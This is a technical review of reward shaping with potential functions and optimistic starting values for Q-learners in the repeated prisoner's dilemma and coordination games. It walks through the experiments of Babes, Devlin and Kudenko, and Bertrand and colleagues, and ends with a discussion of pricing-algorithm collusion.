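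For such learners, the overall level of the starting values matters even when both actions start with the same value. If the level is high, the reward from the first action tends to fall below the learner's estimate, so the learner switches to the other action. If the level is low, the reward tends to exceed the estimate, so the learner repeats the action. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) compares Q-learners that start from the lowest possible value in the prisoner's dilemma with Q-learners that start from the highest. The level affects how they learn, which earlier simplified models missed because they tracked only the probabilities of the players' actions.

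### Pavlov's values as a potential

Babes and colleagues wanted a potential that favours the best memory-one equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so they set each state's potential to its value when both players follow Pavlov. They tested it on a Q-learner playing against an unshaped Q-learner.

At γ = 0.9, the states CC and DD are each worth 30, because two Pavlov players cooperate from then on. After one player has defected alone (CD or DC), both defect once and then cooperate, so those states are each worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.

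If we ignore exploration, the shaped reward for one round for a player in the state of mutual cooperation is the game's reward plus 0.9 times the potential of the next state, minus 30.

| What the player does | Game's reward | 0.9 × next potential | Current potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, and so does its partner | 3 | 27 | −30 | 0 |
| Defects alone | 4 | 25.2 | −30 | −0.8 |
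| Cooperates alone | 0 | 25.2 | −30 | −4.8 |
| Defects, and so does its partner | 1 | 27 | −30 | −2 |

These four payoffs form a Stag Hunt. Against a cooperator, cooperating is better by 0.8, and against a defector, defecting is better by 2.8. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields −4.8(1 − p) on average and defecting yields −0.8p − 2(1 − p). Cooperating is better when

3.6p > 2.8, or p > 7/9,

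which is about 78%. The same threshold applies in the other three states. After mutual defection the table is identical, and after CD or DC every shaped reward is 2 higher, because the player gives up a potential of 28 instead of 30.

The potential produces this change by making it worth 1.8 more to match the partner's action, since 0.9 × (30 − 28) = 1.8. In the original game, defecting is always better by 1. The extra 1.8 turns the gain from defecting against a cooperator into a loss of 0.8, but it also raises the gain from defecting against a defector from 1 to 2.8. The potential therefore encourages cooperation only if the partner cooperates more than half the time, and makes defecting more attractive if the partner cooperates less often than that.

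For general payoffs, the extra reward for matching is γ(R − P). Defecting against a cooperator becomes worse than cooperating when this exceeds T − R, so when γ > (T − R)/(R − P), which is exactly the condition for Pavlov to be an equilibrium. Using Pavlov's values as the potential therefore turns the one-round game into a Stag Hunt only if Pavlov is already a strict equilibrium of the repeated game. At T = 5 it is not, and defecting against a cooperator still gives a higher shaped reward (0.2) than mutual cooperation (0).

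Turning the game into a Stag Hunt does not by itself produce cooperation, because players still have to trust each other. Garrido-Merchán analyses a Stag Hunt in which cooperating is the better choice if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. The players take turns revising their actions and occasionally choose the worse action by mistake. When mistakes are rare, they spend 99.995% of their time at the safe equilibrium, where both defect, although both would do better by cooperating. He lists optimistic starting values among the ways to counteract this.

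Pavlov's potential has the same effect as optimistic starting values. If the shaped learner's own estimates start at 0, mutual cooperation leaves its estimate for cooperating unchanged, because the reward is 0. After CC or DD, each of the other three outcomes lowers the estimate for the action the learner took.

Suppose two shaped learners begin in mutual defection and both defect again. Each estimate for defecting falls to −0.2, so both cooperate in the next round. They receive 0, and their estimates for cooperating do not change. Two unshaped learners whose estimates start at 0 would each receive 1 for defecting. Their estimates for defecting would rise to 0.1, and they would keep defecting until exploration led at least one of them to cooperate.

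Cooperation is still fragile at this point. After mutual cooperation, an untried defection also has an estimate of 0, so a learner may well try it. If one player does, its estimate for defecting falls to −0.08, which discourages it from defecting again. But its partner cooperated alone, so the partner's estimate for cooperating falls to −0.48. The next time both have just cooperated, the partner will prefer to defect.

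The outcome depends on the level of the potential as well as the threshold. A potential of 10 on mutual cooperation and 0 elsewhere sets a far lower threshold, since cooperating is then the better choice if the partner cooperates with probability above 1/9. But two learners whose value estimates start at 0 and who defect twice in a row would each still receive 1 for the second defection, since the potential of mutual defection is 0. This would reinforce defection, and they might not discover the larger reward for a long time. Bertrand and colleagues have proved that sufficiently high starting values can lead Q-learners from defection to Pavlov.

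### Why the long-run incentives stay the same

The one-round table shows the payoffs a shaped learner sees at first, while its estimates of later rewards are still 0. Over many rounds the potentials cancel, and shaping lowers the total for every strategy that starts from mutual cooperation by exactly 30, as the following totals show.

| Partner's strategy | Player's strategy | Game's total | Shaped total |
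|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 40 | 10 |
| Always defect | Always cooperate | 0 | −30 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 10 | −20 |
| Pavlov | Always cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| Pavlov | Always defect | 25.8 | −4.2 |

When the partner always cooperates, the first defection earns the player 0.8 less than cooperating, as in the Stag Hunt. But the player is then in the state DC, where the potential is 28 rather than 30, so each further defection earns 4 + 25.2 − 28 = 1.2. Defecting forever is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.2/(1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 0 for cooperating forever.

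A shaped learner will not learn this immediately. Its first defection lowers its estimate of the value of defecting, and it may return to cooperating for a while. With continued exploration, it visits DC often enough to learn that the state is worth 12 against this partner. Its estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation then moves toward −0.8 + 0.9 × 12 = 10, and the learner exploits its partner as an unshaped learner would.

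A designer might try to overcome a strong temptation to defect by exaggerating the potential. At T = 5, for example, a single defection against a Pavlov player gains 0.2. Suppose the designer lowers the potential of CD and DC from 28 to 24. Defecting alone then gives a shaped reward of 5 + 0.9 × 24 − 30 = −3.4, and the one-round game looks like a Stag Hunt. In the next round, however, both players defect, and the original defector receives 1 + 27 − 24 = 4. Discounted, this is worth 3.6, so the defection still gains 0.2 overall, although a new learner at first sees only the loss.

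The potential can therefore have a lasting effect only through the partner. If early cooperation leads the partner to adopt Pavlov, cooperating becomes the best reply under the game's own rewards, and the learner has no reason to stop once its estimates become accurate. If the partner learns to cooperate unconditionally or to defect, the learner defects once its estimates become accurate. Even a pair that reaches Pavlov may not stay there. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, find that Q-learners with constant exploration and learning rates keep moving from one pair of strategies to another.

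### A test in a coordination game

Devlin and Kudenko compared potentials with plain bonuses in a game based on one from Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*. It is a coordination game rather than a social dilemma, because both agents receive the same payoff and neither can gain at the other's expense. The game can therefore test whether a potential steers agents to a particular equilibrium, but not whether it can overcome a temptation to exploit a partner.

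The first agent chooses between a safe route, with a reward of 9, and a risky one, where the agents receive 10 if their actions match and −10 if they differ. Matching is the best equilibrium, and the safe route is another. Mismatching is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better on the safe route.

The risky route is worth taking only if the agents are more than 95% likely to match, since 10p − 10(1 − p) exceeds 9 only when p is above 0.95. Agents that are still learning to coordinate can easily fall below this probability and settle for the safe route.

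Devlin and Kudenko compared agents without reward shaping with agents given one of two potentials. The "good" potential was highest after a match, and the "bad" one was highest after a mismatch.

| State | Good potential | Bad potential |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 |
| Risky route, before the agents pick | 10 | 10 |
| After a match | 15 | 0 |
| After a mismatch | 0 | 15 |
| Safe route | 0 | 0 |

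Without discounting in this game, the good potential adds 5 for entering the risky route and 5 more for matching, but deducts 10 for mismatching. The bad potential swaps the amounts for matching and mismatching. If the potential returns to zero when the episode ends, the shaping terms add up to −5 on every route.

They ran each version 100 times for 100,000 episodes and measured how the agents behaved once they had settled.

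| Agents | How often they reached the best equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Unshaped | 72% |
| Good potential | 100% |
| Bad potential | About 0% |

The good potential also worked quickly. After 2,000 episodes, agents with this potential were already more likely to match than unshaped agents ever became.

Agents with the bad potential settled on the safe route, never on the mismatch that the potential favoured. They converged after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000. This may be because the potential was equivalent to giving the agents a starting value of 15 for the state after a mismatch, whose true value was −10, and 0 for the state after a match, whose true value was 10. At first, a match lowered their estimates and a mismatch raised them. By the time they had learned how bad a mismatch was, the risky route looked poor, and the first agent could avoid it.

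Agents learned to mismatch only when they received the plain bonuses. With those bonuses, including 10 for entering the risky route, mismatching was worth 30, matching 20, and the safe route 9.

Devlin later repeated the test with different settings, and the results show how hard it can be to predict a potential's effect. The reward for the safe route was only 5, which lowered the required chance of matching from 95% to 75%. That should have made the best equilibrium easier to reach, yet unshaped agents reached it less than 10% of the time. This was probably because they had little time to recover from early mismatches, with only 500 episodes, a learning rate of 0.5 and an exploration rate that began at 0.3 and shrank by 1% per episode.

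In this version the good potential again helped, but agents with the bad potential did better on average than those with the good one. Devlin's explanation is that the bad potential also drew agents onto the risky route, where they had more chances to discover that matching was rewarded. This can explain why the bad potential was better than no shaping, but not why it was better than the good potential, which gave the risky route the same value of 10. A third potential, which favoured the safe route, led the agents to take that route every time.

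Devlin also tried two potentials that kept changing at random throughout training. One drew every value from the range 0 to 50. The other drew values between 35 and 50 for the state after a mismatch and between 0 and 15 for all other states. Agents trained with either potential reached the best equilibrium more often than unshaped agents, and never settled on mismatching. The first potential contained no information about which outcome was best, so it probably helped by making the agents explore more.

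## The experiment with a shaped Q-learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Babes and colleagues had already tried a potential in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where, unlike in Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game, one agent can gain at the other's expense. They gave one of two Q-learners a potential based on the values of the Pavlov strategy and left the other unshaped. The shaped learner had fewer bad runs than an unshaped one in the same position, but its typical run was no better. It also learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated.

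### Leading and following

Babes and colleagues wanted an agent that could both lead and follow, terms from Littman and Stone's *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2002). A follower, such as a Q-learner, treats its partner's strategy as fixed and looks for the best reply to it. A leader assumes its partner will adapt, and plays so that the desired behaviour gives the partner a higher payoff. Tit-for-tat is a leader because a partner that learns the best reply to it will cooperate.

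Two followers can do badly together. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, Littman and Stone paired Q-learners that remembered only their own last action. The learners averaged 1.20 per round, little more than the 1 from mutual defection. Tit-for-tat averaged 2.95 when paired with the same kind of learner.

Leaders have the opposite weakness, since they depend on a partner that adapts. Bully, one of Littman and Stone's leaders, always takes the action that gives it the highest reward once its partner has adapted. In Chicken, Bully always defects, which works well against a Q-learner, but two Bullies defect on each other forever. An agent that doesn't know what kind of partner it has would therefore benefit from combining the two roles.

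In *Establishing Reputation Using Social Commitment in Repeated Games*, Crandall and Goodrich shaped a Q-learner by changing how it chooses its actions. The agent estimates the payoff of each action and also gives each action a social value, which is higher if the action rewards the partner for cooperating or punishes it for defecting. It then picks the action with the highest estimated payoff among those with an acceptable social value. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma played on a grid, it taught a follower to cooperate after about 730 rounds, while two followers settled on mutual defection. It was less reliable as a follower. Against tit-for-tat it earned about 21.2 per round, compared with 24 for mutual cooperation, and it sometimes fell into alternating exploitation or mutual defection.

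Babes and colleagues took a simpler approach. They kept an ordinary Q-learner, which can already act as a follower, and shaped its rewards with a potential function so that it would act more like a leader early on.

### The design

The experiment used the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier examples (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1), with one round of memory. The learners used γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and neither their exploration nor their learning rates declined over time.

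Babes and colleagues tested four strategies: always cooperate, tit-for-tat, a plain Q-learner and the shaped Q-learner. They included the first two partly because careless attempts to reward cooperation or retaliation can produce them.

Each strategy played against two partners:

- The first was an unshaped Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.02. A strategy counted as a good leader if it scored close to 3 against this partner. Babes and colleagues did not expect any strategy to do reliably better than that, because a Q-learner will not let itself be exploited indefinitely.
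- The second always cooperated. A strategy counted as a good follower if it scored close to 4, the payoff for defecting on a cooperator every time.

The plain and shaped learners being tested both had a learning rate of 0.01, half that of their learning partner. Each pairing played 40,000 rounds, and the score was the tested strategy's average reward over the last 5,000. Babes and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times and required a strategy to meet the standard in at least 75% of runs.

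Babes and colleagues started the shaped learner's table at Pavlov's values instead of giving it a shaping reward, because a fixed potential is equivalent to a choice of starting values. The plain learner's table started at 0.

### Fewer bad runs

The first three columns of scores are against the Q-learner, and the last is against the partner that always cooperated.

| Strategy | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Median against always cooperate |
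|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.110 | 3.000 |
| Plain Q-learner | 1.507 | 2.781 | 2.923 | 3.965 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.926 | 2.930 | 2.933 | 3.000 |
| Shaped Q-learner | 2.253 | 2.786 | 2.811 | 3.965 |

Shaping raised the 25th percentile by about 0.75, left the median almost unchanged and lowered the 75th percentile by about 0.11. So it helped by making bad runs less common. That is useful to a designer who gets only one run, but the effect is smaller than Babes and colleagues describe. They write that the shaped learner led its partner to cooperate consistently, with "average reward around 3 for all percentiles". But a quarter of its runs scored 2.253 or less, so calling it a good leader depends on treating 2.253 as close to 3.

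Exploration makes a score of exactly 3 unrealistic for a cooperating pair. How often the learners took an action they did not intend can be estimated from the scores. Against a constant cooperator, each accidental cooperation lowers a defecting learner's total by 1, so a score of 3.965 implies accidents in 3.5% of rounds. The constant cooperator's score of 0.105 implies the same rate, since it gains 3 from each accident, and so does tit-for-tat's 2.930. The stated rule, a random action 10% of the time, should produce 5%. Babes and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it affects all the learners alike and so does not bias the comparison.

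With accidents in 3.5% of rounds, two Pavlov players would average about 2.80, and two players who always meant to defect would average 1.07. The shaped learner's median and 75th percentile are both within 0.02 of the Pavlov figure, which suggests that in many runs the potential steered the pair to the equilibrium it was built from. Its 25th percentile is what a learner would score by spending about two-thirds of the last 5,000 rounds in Pavlov play and the rest in mutual defection. The plain learner's 25th percentile corresponds to only a quarter of those rounds in Pavlov play.

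The same calculation suggests why shaping lowered the 75th percentile. Pavlov's response to accidents lowers a pair's average score by about 0.13 per round. Two players who tried to cooperate in every round, whatever had just happened, would average 2.93, close to the plain learner's 2.923. Always trying to cooperate is not an equilibrium, but learners that never stop exploring can spend time away from equilibrium. The plain learner may also have been exploiting its partner some of the time. The published scores cover only one player in each pair, so we can't tell from them whether it was.

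Plain Q-learners also did much better here than in Littman and Stone's experiment, where a pair averaged 1.20. The temptation to defect was smaller, the learners remembered both players' actions, and their learning rates were lower. As a result, half of the plain learner's runs scored above 2.78, which left little room for shaping to improve the typical run. Babes and colleagues acknowledge that two plain Q-learners can reach mutual cooperation in this game, though less reliably. They also observe that plain pairs take longer to settle, so a longer experiment might have shown a smaller gap in the 25th percentile.

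### Was it Pavlov's values or just high ones?

The shaped learner's starting values were much higher than the plain learner's, at about 30 instead of 0, and they were also 2 higher after the players had chosen the same action than after they had chosen different ones. Only the second difference is specific to Pavlov, and Babes and colleagues did not test the two separately.

Starting all of a learner's values at 30 would be equivalent to giving every state a potential of 30, which subtracts 3 from every reward. Mutual defection would then yield −2 and mutual cooperation 0, so a new learner's value for defecting would soon fall below its value for cooperating and it would try cooperating, much as it does with Pavlov's values. But defecting against a cooperator would yield 1, compared with −0.8 under Pavlov's potential. If the pattern of values matters, a learner that starts at 30 everywhere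 should leave mutual defection about as easily as one that starts with Pavlov's values, but have more trouble maintaining cooperation.

High values alone might have helped. In Devlin's coordination game, potentials that changed at random improved the results, probably because they made the agents explore more. A third group of learners in the prisoner's dilemma, with a flat starting value of 30, would have shown how much of the improvement came from Pavlov.

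Babes and colleagues also report no results for two shaped learners playing each other. A designer who controls both agents would want to know whether shaping both makes cooperation more reliable than shaping one.

### Exploiting a cooperator

Against the partner that always cooperated, the shaped and plain learners had identical scores at all three percentiles, from 3.963 to 3.967. By the end, the shaped learner was defecting as often as exploration allowed, as expected when the potentials cancel.

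For Babes and colleagues this was a success, because they wanted an agent that does well for itself, and against an unconditional cooperator that means defecting. A designer who wants cooperation might see it as a failure, because the cooperator earns only about 0.105 per round and the two players together earn 4.07 instead of 6.

Tit-for-tat looks better from that designer's point of view. It led the Q-learner to cooperate in nearly every run, with a 25th percentile score of 2.926, and it never exploited the cooperator. It failed Babes and colleagues' test only because it earned 3 against the cooperator when it could have earned 4. The median scores against the two partners add up to 6.75 for the shaped learner and 5.93 for tit-for-tat, so an agent concerned only with its own reward would do better as the shaped learner. It would do equally well as the plain learner, which also totals 6.75.

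The shaped learner does have one practical advantage over tit-for-tat, which is that it can change its strategy. Tit-for-tat would never stop cooperating with a constant cooperator, and a leader that cooperated unconditionally would be exploited forever. The shaped learner starts with a bias toward cooperation but loses it if experience shows that another strategy earns more reward. This flexibility also causes its other main weakness.

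### When the partner learns too slowly

Babes and colleagues warn that the shaped learner's success seems sensitive to the learning rates. If its partner learns too slowly, the shaped learner adapts first, becomes the follower, and loses the advantage of shaping.

Usui and Ueda studied an extreme case that makes the reason clearer, in which players take turns learning and one keeps its strategy fixed while the other finds a complete best reply. Suppose the shaped learner has begun to play Pavlov and its partner always defects. If the partner learns first, its best reply to Pavlov at γ = 0.9 is Pavlov, and both players then cooperate. If the shaped learner goes first, its best reply to constant defection is to defect, and both players keep defecting. The equilibrium they reach therefore depends on which player keeps its strategy fixed for longer.

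In the 2008 experiment both players learned at once, but the partner moved each estimate 2% of the way toward the latest evidence and the shaped learner only 1%. This gave the partner some time to learn that cooperation was worthwhile before the shaped learner stopped cooperating. Babes and colleagues report results for only this pair of learning rates, so it is unclear how slow a partner has to be before the advantage disappears, or whether shaping would still help if both learned at the same rate.

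A designer could lower the shaped learner's learning rate to make it a more persistent leader. But it would then take longer to find the best reply to a fixed partner, and a partner that always defects would exploit it for longer. Babes and colleagues think some such conflict is unavoidable for an agent that tries to lead and follow at the same time. This conflict is a serious limitation in practice, because a designer who controls only one agent usually can't choose how fast the other one learns.

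### Games where the players want different equilibria

Babes and colleagues add that shaping could guide learners to a particular equilibrium in games such as Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. The researchers mention further experiments that suggest this use of shaping works, but give no data from them.

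Even if it works, the result may not be cooperation. In Chicken, a leader would naturally steer toward the equilibrium in which it defects and its partner gives way. Littman and Stone found this incentive in a version of Chicken. Bully averaged 3.37 against Q-learners by always defecting, more than it could have earned from mutual cooperation, while a partner that gives way gets only 1.5. As an agent gets better at leading in such a game, it matters more whose interests its designer had in mind.

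### Later work

In their short 2008 paper, Babes and colleagues called their experiments preliminary. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a version that adds the missing comparisons.

The most direct extension is *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2012). They describe social reward shaping as a way to alter the basins of attraction of a game's equilibria, and use it in TeamUP, an agent for a three-player game. Each player picks one of twelve places around an island for a lemonade stand, and earns more the farther its stand is from the others. The rewards always add up to 24, so the three cannot all gain by cooperating. Two players can still cooperate by placing their stands on opposite sides of the island, which gives them 18 to share and leaves the third with 6.

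TeamUP's potential was highest in states where another player was following it and lowest in states where the other two had teamed up against it. Munoz de Cote and colleagues reran an earlier tournament with TeamUP included, and it came first, averaging 8.58 per round against 8.46 for the original winner. But they did not enter a version without the potential, and TeamUP also had a new way of classifying its opponents and planning ahead, so its win is weak evidence about the effect of shaping. The cooperation also came at a third player's expense.

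Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) also aimed to lead a partner, but instead of using a potential they made one agent's reward depend on its partner's. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, they point out that choosing a suitable potential requires knowing the structure of the game. The 2008 experiment required this knowledge because Babes and colleagues had to identify Pavlov as the best equilibrium before they could compute its values.

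More recent work trains an agent to influence how its partner learns, a method called opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies this method to large language model agents. In a repeated Stag Hunt, pairs with no opponent-shaping agent settled on the worse equilibrium in 90% of runs, while an agent trained to shape its partner could lead the pair to the better one.

Two of the original researchers returned to the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs in a more theoretical study. *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) analyses Q-learners that have no memory of the previous round and learn in infinitely small steps. These learners have no cooperative equilibrium, but their starting values still affect their behaviour. Low values lead to permanent mutual defection. With some higher values, the learners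 cooperate until one discovers through exploration that defecting earns more. It exploits the other until both are defecting, then both return to cooperating, and the cycle never settles. In one simulation the two players averaged about 2.75 and 2.45, far above the 1 for mutual defection. High starting values can therefore raise scores even where learners cannot play Pavlov, which is another reason to want the comparison with a flat starting value.

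A larger set of simulations suggests that the game's payoffs can matter more than the learners' starting values. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, paired Q-learners with one round of memory across many versions of the game, with learning rates and exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1. He counted a pair as cooperative only if its strategies restored cooperation after mutual defection and did not let one player repeatedly exploit the other. Optimistic and pessimistic starting values produced about the same boundary between games in which such strategies emerged and games dominated by defection.

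This is compatible with the 2008 result, because starting values could make bad runs rarer in one game without changing which games lead to cooperation. But it suggests that a designer should not expect a potential to produce cooperation where the payoffs strongly favour defection, even if a cooperative equilibrium exists.

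## Starting values that lead Q-learners to cooperate, and how long they matter

High starting values can lead Q-learners to cooperate even if their tables initially favour defection in every state. Bertrand and colleagues prove this for a Q-learner playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If certain starting values are optimistic enough, the pair moves from always defecting to Pavlov. The simplest version of the theorem has no exploration, so each player always takes the action with the higher estimate.

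### From always defect to Pavlov

Both copies use the same table, and play begins after a round of mutual defection. Since neither copy explores, they always choose the same action, and the only states that occur are DD and CC. The outcome therefore depends on only four of the table's eight entries. Q(DD, C) is the estimated value of cooperating after mutual defection, and the other entries are named the same way. The numbers below use the payoffs from the earlier examples (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1) and γ = 0.9.

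In the first phase, both players defect in every round and each receives a reward of 1, so Q(DD, D) falls toward 10, the value of endless mutual defection. Q(DD, C) keeps its starting value because neither player tries cooperating. If Q(DD, C) started above 10, Q(DD, D) eventually falls below it, and both players cooperate.

In the second phase they cooperate only after mutual defection (DD) and still defect after mutual cooperation (CC), a strategy Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift. Two lose-shift players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and average 2 per round. For a player about to defect, this alternation is worth (1 + 0.9 × 3)/(1 − 0.81), or about 19.47, and Q(CC, D) falls toward that number. If Q(CC, C) started above 19.47, Q(CC, D) eventually drops below Q(CC, C). The players then cooperate after mutual cooperation as well, which makes their strategy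 Pavlov.

In the third phase, the players cooperate in every round, and Q(CC, C) moves toward 30, the value of endless mutual cooperation. If it started below 30, it can only rise. Q(CC, D) no longer changes, so they never switch back to defecting.

| Starting value | Permitted range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Q(DD, C) | 10 to 19.47 | Above 10, the players eventually try cooperating. Below 19.47, the estimate rises once they do. |
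| Q(DD, D) | Between Q(DD, C) and Q(CC, C) | The players start by defecting, and defecting does not become attractive again in the second phase. |
| Q(CC, C) | 19.47 to 30 | Above 19.47, the alternation ends. Below 30, cooperation lasts. |
| Q(CC, D) | Above Q(CC, C) | The initial strategy is always defect. |
| CD and DC entries | Higher for defecting | The initial strategy is always defect, and Pavlov also defects in these states. |

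For other payoffs, the three limits are P/(1 − γ), (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) and R/(1 − γ).

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1 and the table starts with Q(DD, D) = 20, Q(DD, C) = 15, Q(CC, D) = 27 and Q(CC, C) = 25. The players defect for 69 rounds before Q(DD, D) falls below 15. They then alternate between cooperating and defecting for four rounds, after which Q(CC, D) is 24.93 and they cooperate permanently. The length of each phase is proportional to 1/α, so halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of rounds in each.

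Bertrand and colleagues show runs in which breaking one of their conditions kept the learners from reaching Pavlov. But the conditions are stricter than necessary. For example, a learner that played for a long time against a partner choosing at random would come to value defecting at 25 and cooperating at 24 in every state. These values break two of the conditions, because Q(DD, C) is above 19.47 and Q(DD, D) is above Q(CC, C). Two players who start with these values and a learning rate of 0.1 still reach Pavlov, after 7 rounds of defection and 14 of alternation.

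The values in this table are the same in all four states, so nothing in it is specific to Pavlov. Babes and colleagues' experiment did not separate the effect of Pavlov's values from the effect of high values, but for two identical learners that never explore, high starting values alone are enough to produce cooperation.

The temptation payoff T does not appear in any of the conditions, because two players that always act alike never receive the payoff for defecting alone. At T = 5, where Pavlov is not an equilibrium at any discount factor below 1, they would follow exactly the same path and cooperate forever. Bertrand and colleagues assume throughout that γ is high enough for Pavlov to be an equilibrium, but that assumption matters only once the players explore.

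### Reaching these values with a potential

A potential raises the initial estimates for both actions in a state by the same amount, so it cannot turn an initial preference for defection into one for cooperation. The theorem does not require players to prefer cooperation at the start. They begin by defecting and change because defection turns out worse than they estimated, and a potential can make their initial estimates high enough for this to happen.

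Take two learners that have already settled into always defecting. Their estimates are accurate, at 10 for defecting and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for cooperating in every state. The designer now adds a fixed potential, which has the same effect as adding Φ to the starting values. The table meets Bertrand and colleagues' conditions if

- Φ(DD) is between 1 and 10.47,
- Φ(CC) is between 10.47 and 21, and
- Φ(CC) exceeds Φ(DD) by more than 1.

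With Φ(DD) = 5 and Φ(CC) = 15, for example, the reward for each round of mutual defection is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5 instead of 1. The estimate for defecting falls from 10 toward 5 and drops below 9 after 23 rounds. Both players then cooperate once, defect once, and play Pavlov from then on.

More generally, a suitable potential exists whenever, after mutual defection, the table's value for defecting minus its value for cooperating is less than (R − P)/(1 − γ), which is 20 in this game. The size of this difference in the other states does not matter.

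A potential of 10 on mutual cooperation and 0 elsewhere doesn't get the learners out of mutual defection, because it leaves Q(DD, D) at 10 and Q(DD, C) at 9. To get them out, the designer has to raise the potential of mutual defection.

A potential of 15 on every state produces the table of 25s and 24s from the earlier example, and it changes the rewards only by subtracting 1.5 from each. So in this idealised setting, the designer can turn two defectors into Pavlov players by lowering every payoff by the same amount.

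The designer has to shape both learners. Suppose only one has the potential of 5 on DD and 15 on CC, and its partner remains an unshaped defector. After 23 rounds the shaped learner cooperates alone and receives 0. Its estimate for cooperating immediately drops below its estimate for defecting, so it goes back to defecting. Meanwhile, its partner receives 4 for defecting, which raises the partner's estimate for defecting from 10 to 10.3, the opposite of what the designer intended.

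### Exploration and the shared table

Bertrand and colleagues extend the theorem to players that explore. For any target probability below 1, if ε and α are small enough, the players reach either Pavlov or lose-shift with at least that probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The proof bounds how often the players explore and how far each exploratory action can move an estimate. One update changes an estimate by at most α(T − S)/(1 − γ), which is 40α here. At α = 0.1, an update could move an estimate by as much as 4, enough to reverse the narrow margins between the estimates, so the guarantee needs a small learning rate.

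The guarantee is also weaker than the one without exploration. It counts lose-shift as cooperative, although two lose-shift players defect in half of all rounds and lose-shift is not an equilibrium. It covers only reaching a cooperative strategy, and the players may later leave that strategy.

Bertrand and colleagues ran their experiments with payoffs R = 3.6, S = 1.8, T = 3.8 and P = 2, and with γ = 0.6. Cooperation is easy in this game because defecting on a cooperator gains only 0.2, while mutual cooperation yields 1.6 more than mutual defection. Pavlov is therefore an equilibrium at any γ above 0.125, compared with 0.5 in the game used in this report. At ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the average over 100 runs was almost the same as without exploration. They then varied ε and α, with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each combination. Cooperation was more likely when both were small, and it never occurred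 at ε = 0.2.

They attribute the failure at ε = 0.2 to Pavlov no longer being an equilibrium, but by their own formula it remains one up to an ε of about 0.26 for these payoffs. More likely, frequent exploration kept the learners' estimates from settling, or moved the pair out of Pavlov soon after they reached it.

Bertrand and colleagues name the Q-table shared by both players as the major limitation of their analysis. Without exploration, sharing makes no difference as long as the two learners start with identical tables and learn at the same rate, because their experiences are identical and separate tables would stay the same. With exploration, one player can defect alone, receiving 4 while its partner receives 0, and two independent learners would then update their tables differently. In Bertrand and colleagues' algorithm, both players choose from one table, which the program updates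 only from the first player's experience, so their value estimates cannot diverge.

Simulations suggest that learners with separate tables can still cooperate, though less steadily. In Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, cited by Bertrand and colleagues, such players kept changing strategies but played Pavlov most of the time. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also finds that two Q-learners come to act like Pavlov players if they have a strong memory and look far ahead. Otherwise they become tolerant of each other's defections, and cooperation breaks down.

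### The same effect in neural networks

A designer can set the starting values in a table directly, but a neural network's starting values depend on its random initial weights. Bertrand and colleagues therefore first trained a small network against a partner that chose at random. Defecting is the best reply to such a partner, so the network learned to always defect. It also learned fairly high values, because a random partner cooperates half the time.

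This only approximates the conditions of the theorem. With the payoffs from their experiments and γ = 0.6, accurate values against a random partner are 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating, but the theorem requires Q(DD, C) to be between 5 and 6.5. However, the table of 25s and 24s shows that learners can reach Pavlov from starting values outside the theorem's ranges.

The network then played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. In each of the 10,000 iterations it learned from a batch of 16,384 rounds. It began to cooperate after CD, then after DD and then after CC. Around iteration 6,000 it went back to defecting after CD, which left it playing Pavlov. The tabular learners also end up playing Pavlov, but they never cooperate after CD along the way.

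The evidence is limited. Bertrand and colleagues report only five runs, all with a network that played itself, and their paper gives the length of initial training as both 500 and 600 iterations and γ as both 0.6 and 0.8. They did not test networks without the initial training, so it is unclear how much of the cooperation came from the starting values.

### Collusion between pricing algorithms

If the two players are competing shops, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other shop. Economists call mutual cooperation in this setting collusion, and it is good for the shops and bad for their customers. Bertrand and colleagues have this setting in mind, and note that by 2015 a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers already used pricing algorithms. They also cite a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after stations adopted such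 algorithms, but only when several competitors had done so.

Bertrand and colleagues distinguish two ways algorithms might keep prices high. Learners with no memory can do so by accident, because they have not yet discovered that undercutting is profitable. Pavlov players keep prices high by retaliating, so a shop that undercuts its rival loses the high price in the next round. Bertrand and colleagues consider retaliation the stronger form of collusion, because neither shop can gain by deviating alone.

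According to Meylahn and Schäfer, collusion between algorithms is most likely legal under current antitrust law. They add that showing that algorithms cooperate most of the time is not enough to establish collusion, because one would also have to show that firms have an incentive to use these algorithms.

The theorem suggests that optimistic starting values can lead a pair of learners to high prices even when each is rewarded only for its own profit, so a regulator who checked only the algorithms' rewards would find nothing wrong. However, the theorem assumes that both players start with the same optimistic table, and a firm normally controls only its own.

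### How long the starting values matter

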